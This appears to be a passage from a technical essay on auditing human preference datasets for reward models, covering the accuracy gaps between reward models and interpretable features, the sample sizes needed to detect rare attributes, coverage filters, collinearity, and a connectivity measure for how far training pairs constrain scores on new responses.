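where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the reward model on Community Alignment, the formula turns an AUC of 0.769 into an accuracy of 69.9%, close to the 68.6% that Movva and colleagues measured. On HH-RLHF, it gives 71.5% for their reward model and 56% for the 32 features. The two reward models are therefore about equally accurate, but the two sets of features are about 15 points apart.

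The studies also used different pairs. Sharma's come only from the helpful part, while Movva's cover both parts. A regression with one weight for refusals can't account for refusing being appropriate for some requests and not others. Running the autoencoder's features on the helpful part alone would show how much the difference in pairs matters, but neither paper reports that result.

GPT-4 also read the whole conversation, whereas the autoencoder's embeddings cover only the responses. When Movva and colleagues included the prompt in the embeddings, AUC on HH-RLHF stayed about the same (0.645). They suggest this is because a response often reveals what the user asked for. But the test is only partial, because the regression still applies the same weights whatever the request. Information about how the prompt and response relate did help on HH-RLHF, though most of the gap to the reward model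 remained.

Most of the gap in AUC between the reward model and the autoencoder's features on HH-RLHF arises before the autoencoder is applied. The total gap is 0.202, and a regression on the full embeddings already falls 0.142 short of the reward model. The embeddings may lack the necessary information, or a simple regression may be unable to use it, and these results can't show which.

GPT-4, by contrast, read the text itself and answered some very broad questions about it, which seems the most likely reason for Sharma's much higher accuracy. Researchers could test this by having a language model score both lists of features on the same pairs, then fitting the same regression to each list.

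### Why matching the reward model isn't enough

An audit's list of attributes could match the reward model exactly and still be incomplete. The reward model learns from the same labels, which give neither it nor the audit any evidence about an attribute that never differs within pairs. For example, if the two responses in every pair were equally rude, the audit and the reward model could predict every choice in the data correctly without any information about whether people mind rudeness.

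A rare attribute can also matter a great deal to people but hardly affect accuracy. An attribute with 1% coverage and an 80% win rate adds only 0.3 percentage points to accuracy (half its win-loss margin). That is well within the sampling error of the accuracy that Sharma and colleagues measured, so their comparison couldn't show that such an attribute was missing.

Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 128 features instead of 32 and found dozens of distinct differences between responses that the shorter list for Community Alignment had left out. These omissions were not apparent from the AUC.

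### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose an LLM annotator checks 300 random pairs for an attribute and finds no differences. If the attribute's true coverage, the share of pairs in which it differs, is c, the chance of this result is (1 − c)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when c is 1%. The attribute could therefore still differ in around 1% of pairs, or about 1,600 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set. In general, finding no differences in n pairs puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on coverage, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. If the annotator misses half of all differences, the limit doubles.

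Finding out whether people prefer the attribute takes more data. The number of differing pairs needed to distinguish a win rate q from 50% is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − 0.5)²

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference.

| True win rate | Differing pairs needed | Total pairs at 10% coverage | Total pairs at 1% coverage |
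|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 7,830 | 78,300 |
| 60% | 194 | 1,940 | 19,400 |
| 70% | 47 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 80% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Real audits usually need more pairs than this:

- Testing many attributes requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. For the 24 features in HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues required p < 0.0021, which raises the 194 to about 380.
- If the LLM annotator picks the wrong response in a random fifth of differing pairs, a 60% win rate looks like 56%, and detecting it takes about 540 differing pairs.
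- Pairs may not be independent. If only the chosen response in a Community Alignment set of four mentions the environment, a single decision counts as three wins.

The number of preferences an audit finds depends partly on the size of the dataset. Movva and colleagues found that 29 of 31 features significantly predicted choices in Community Alignment, compared with 7 of 22 in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment is the largest dataset they studied, so smaller effects could reach significance there, and the counts don't show that Arena's voters had fewer preferences.

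Small samples also exaggerate the preferences that reach significance. If an attribute differs in 50 pairs and its true win rate is 60%, it needs at least 33 wins (66%) to be significant at the 5% level. This happens about a quarter of the time, and the estimated win rate is then always too high. The narrow prior that Sharma and colleagues used has the opposite effect, since it pulls estimates for rare attributes towards 50%.

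### What the filters remove

Findeis and colleagues set a minimum coverage of 10% for Inverse Constitutional AI. This threshold would remove a principle with 8% coverage and a 90% win rate, but keep one with 60% coverage and a 53% win rate, even though the first has a larger win-loss margin (6.4 points versus 3.6).

ICAI+ has a lower cutoff, but it tests each principle on at most 100 pairs, so a principle with 2% coverage would apply to about two of them. It would have to match the labels on both to reach the usual minimum accuracy of 55%. At this coverage, the test can hardly distinguish a principle with a true win rate of 60%, which would pass 36% of the time, from one unrelated to the labels, which would pass 25% of the time.

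When comparing datasets, Movva and colleagues left out features that differed in fewer than 5% of pairs, a stricter cutoff than their sample required. With 10,000 pairs per dataset, a feature that differed in 2% of them would have given about 200 pairs, enough to detect a 60% win rate at the 5% significance level. The cutoff keeps the chart readable, but the omitted results would also be useful because they show which attributes rarely differ in each dataset.

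An autoencoder can also filter out rare differences, though less visibly, because it has only 32 features. Some rare differences do get a feature. One feature in Chatbot Arena, with a prevalence of 1%, concerns ignoring an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". Another in PRISM, with a prevalence of 2%, concerns the lack of real information about Israel and Palestine. These differences probably change the embedding a lot when they occur. A rare and subtle difference, such as a slightly condescending tone, is less likely to get a feature.

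Researchers also remove whole groups of pairs before the analysis. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because correctness may dominate people's choices. (Their appendix says they removed "subjective" pairs instead, presumably by mistake.) They also excluded prompts in languages other than English, which removes any Community Alignment conversations that French, Italian or Brazilian annotators held in their own languages. A developer who trains on the full dataset will still train on these pairs, but can't use the audit to find out what a model will learn from them.

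### Attributes that differ together

Common attributes can also be hard to separate. *From Weights to Words* (2026) starts from the problem that the options people compare differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear what led to a choice.

In an ordinary linear regression, overlap between attributes multiplies the variance of a coefficient by

1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the attribute's variation that the other attributes predict. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. If they were equally correlated within pairs, R² would be at least 0.88, and estimating either coefficient would take at least 8.6 times as many pairs for the same precision.

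Sharma and colleagues checked for this problem by calculating the correlations between the estimates for different features. Apart from the two features about agreeing with the user, the correlations were weaker than 0.3, and the researchers concluded that they had enough data to separate the features.

This check works well when two features overlap, but it can miss overlap among many features. Suppose GPT-4's general impression of a response affected all 23 features, so that every pair had a correlation of 0.8. In an ordinary regression, the correlation between any two coefficient estimates would then be only about −0.05, because the other 21 features already account for most of what the two share. Yet each standard error would be 2.2 times as large as without the overlap. The width of each coefficient's interval is therefore a better guide, and Sharma and colleagues publish those intervals.

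### What more labels can't settle

Near-constant attributes and overlapping attributes cause the same underlying problem, which Pukdee and colleagues describe with a measure called connectivity. They point out that preference data define a probability only for pairs of responses that could appear in the dataset. For any other pair, the prediction depends on the form of the model. Connectivity measures how far the training pairs constrain scores on a different set of responses:

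λ = the smallest possible value of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

Here f and g are two scoring functions the model could learn, and Δf is the difference between f's scores for the two responses in a pair. The numerator measures how much f and g disagree on the training pairs. The denominator measures how much they disagree on the new responses, comparing responses to the same prompt. If λ is zero, two scoring functions can agree on every training pair and still rank new responses differently, however many labels the annotators provide.

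When the score is a weighted sum of attributes, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. If the new responses vary equally and independently in every attribute, this is the variation within training pairs of whichever combination of attributes varies least. With differences coded as +1, 0 or −1, the invented examples work out as follows:

| Attributes | λ |
|---|---|
| Headings differ in 60% of pairs and admitted uncertainty in 3%, independently | 0.03 |
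| Two attributes differ in the same 60% of pairs and favour the same response in 95% of those | 0.06 |
| Any set that includes an attribute that never differs | 0 |

The attributes in the second row are each common, but estimates of their separate weights are about as imprecise as the estimate for a single attribute with 6% coverage would be.

In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues found that low connectivity reliably led to poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts and responses that another reward model had relabeled.

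| Training data | Connectivity to UltraFeedback (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| Reddit | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity did worst, but PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF even though its connectivity was much lower. This is modest evidence because it comes from four datasets, one of which supplied the test. The measure could still be useful in an audit because it doesn't require preference labels on the training pairs. But it depends on how the model represents the text, so it would miss any attribute the representation leaves out.

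More data also can't correct a model of the wrong form. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no single set of scores could reproduce and increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When a single set of scores could reproduce the preferences, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

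They show that in such cases the Bradley–Terry model fits the best available compromise, giving more weight to comparisons that occur more often. An audit that gives refusals a single coefficient does the same. If the dataset contained more dangerous requests, that coefficient could change even if the annotators judged each kind of request as before.

### Finding attributes that hardly vary

Researchers need information from outside the pairs to find an attribute that is nearly constant. One option is to write a checklist without looking at the data, for example from a developer's guidelines or surveys of what people want. An LLM annotator can then check each response for each attribute.

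The annotator should record whether each response has the attribute, as well as which has more of it. If it only compares the responses, two polite replies and two rude replies both count as "no difference". Feedback Forensics already collects this information by letting the annotator answer "both" or "neither". If a share p of responses has the attribute and the two responses in a pair are independent, the expected coverage, or share of pairs that differ, is 2p(1 − p). When p is 99%, that is only about 2% of pairs. Coverage much lower than 2p(1 − p) would suggest that the prompt largely determines whether the attribute appears.

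Absolute ratings also show whether pairs can differ much in a quality that comes in degrees. HelpSteer2's coherence scores, for example, are so close to the top of the scale that many pairs can't differ. But raters may adjust their standards to the responses they see. If every response is fairly polite, some raters may save the top score for the politest ones, and the ratings won't show how polite all of them are.

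Neither approach finds an attribute that nobody thought to check. Researchers can look for such attributes by comparing the dataset's responses with answers to the same prompts from other models or from people. Cheng and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find that models accept the user's framing of a personal problem more often than people do (90% against 60%). Detecting a gap that large takes only about 30 responses from each source. Researchers could also train an autoencoder on the differences between the dataset's responses and the outside ones, without listing any attributes in advance. A feature that nearly always differs in the same direction may reflect an attribute that the dataset holds constant.

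Comparing chat assistants with each other won't reveal what they all have in common, so the choice of outside sources matters. These comparisons can still reveal what one dataset lacks, such as the refusal features found in PRISM but not in Community Alignment.

None of these methods shows whether people like the attribute. To find that out, researchers have to collect labels on new pairs that differ in it. About 194 such pairs are enough to detect a 60% win rate, compared with 19,400 ordinary pairs if only 1% of them differ in the attribute. The new pairs should be as similar as possible in other respects, or the labels may reflect other differences.
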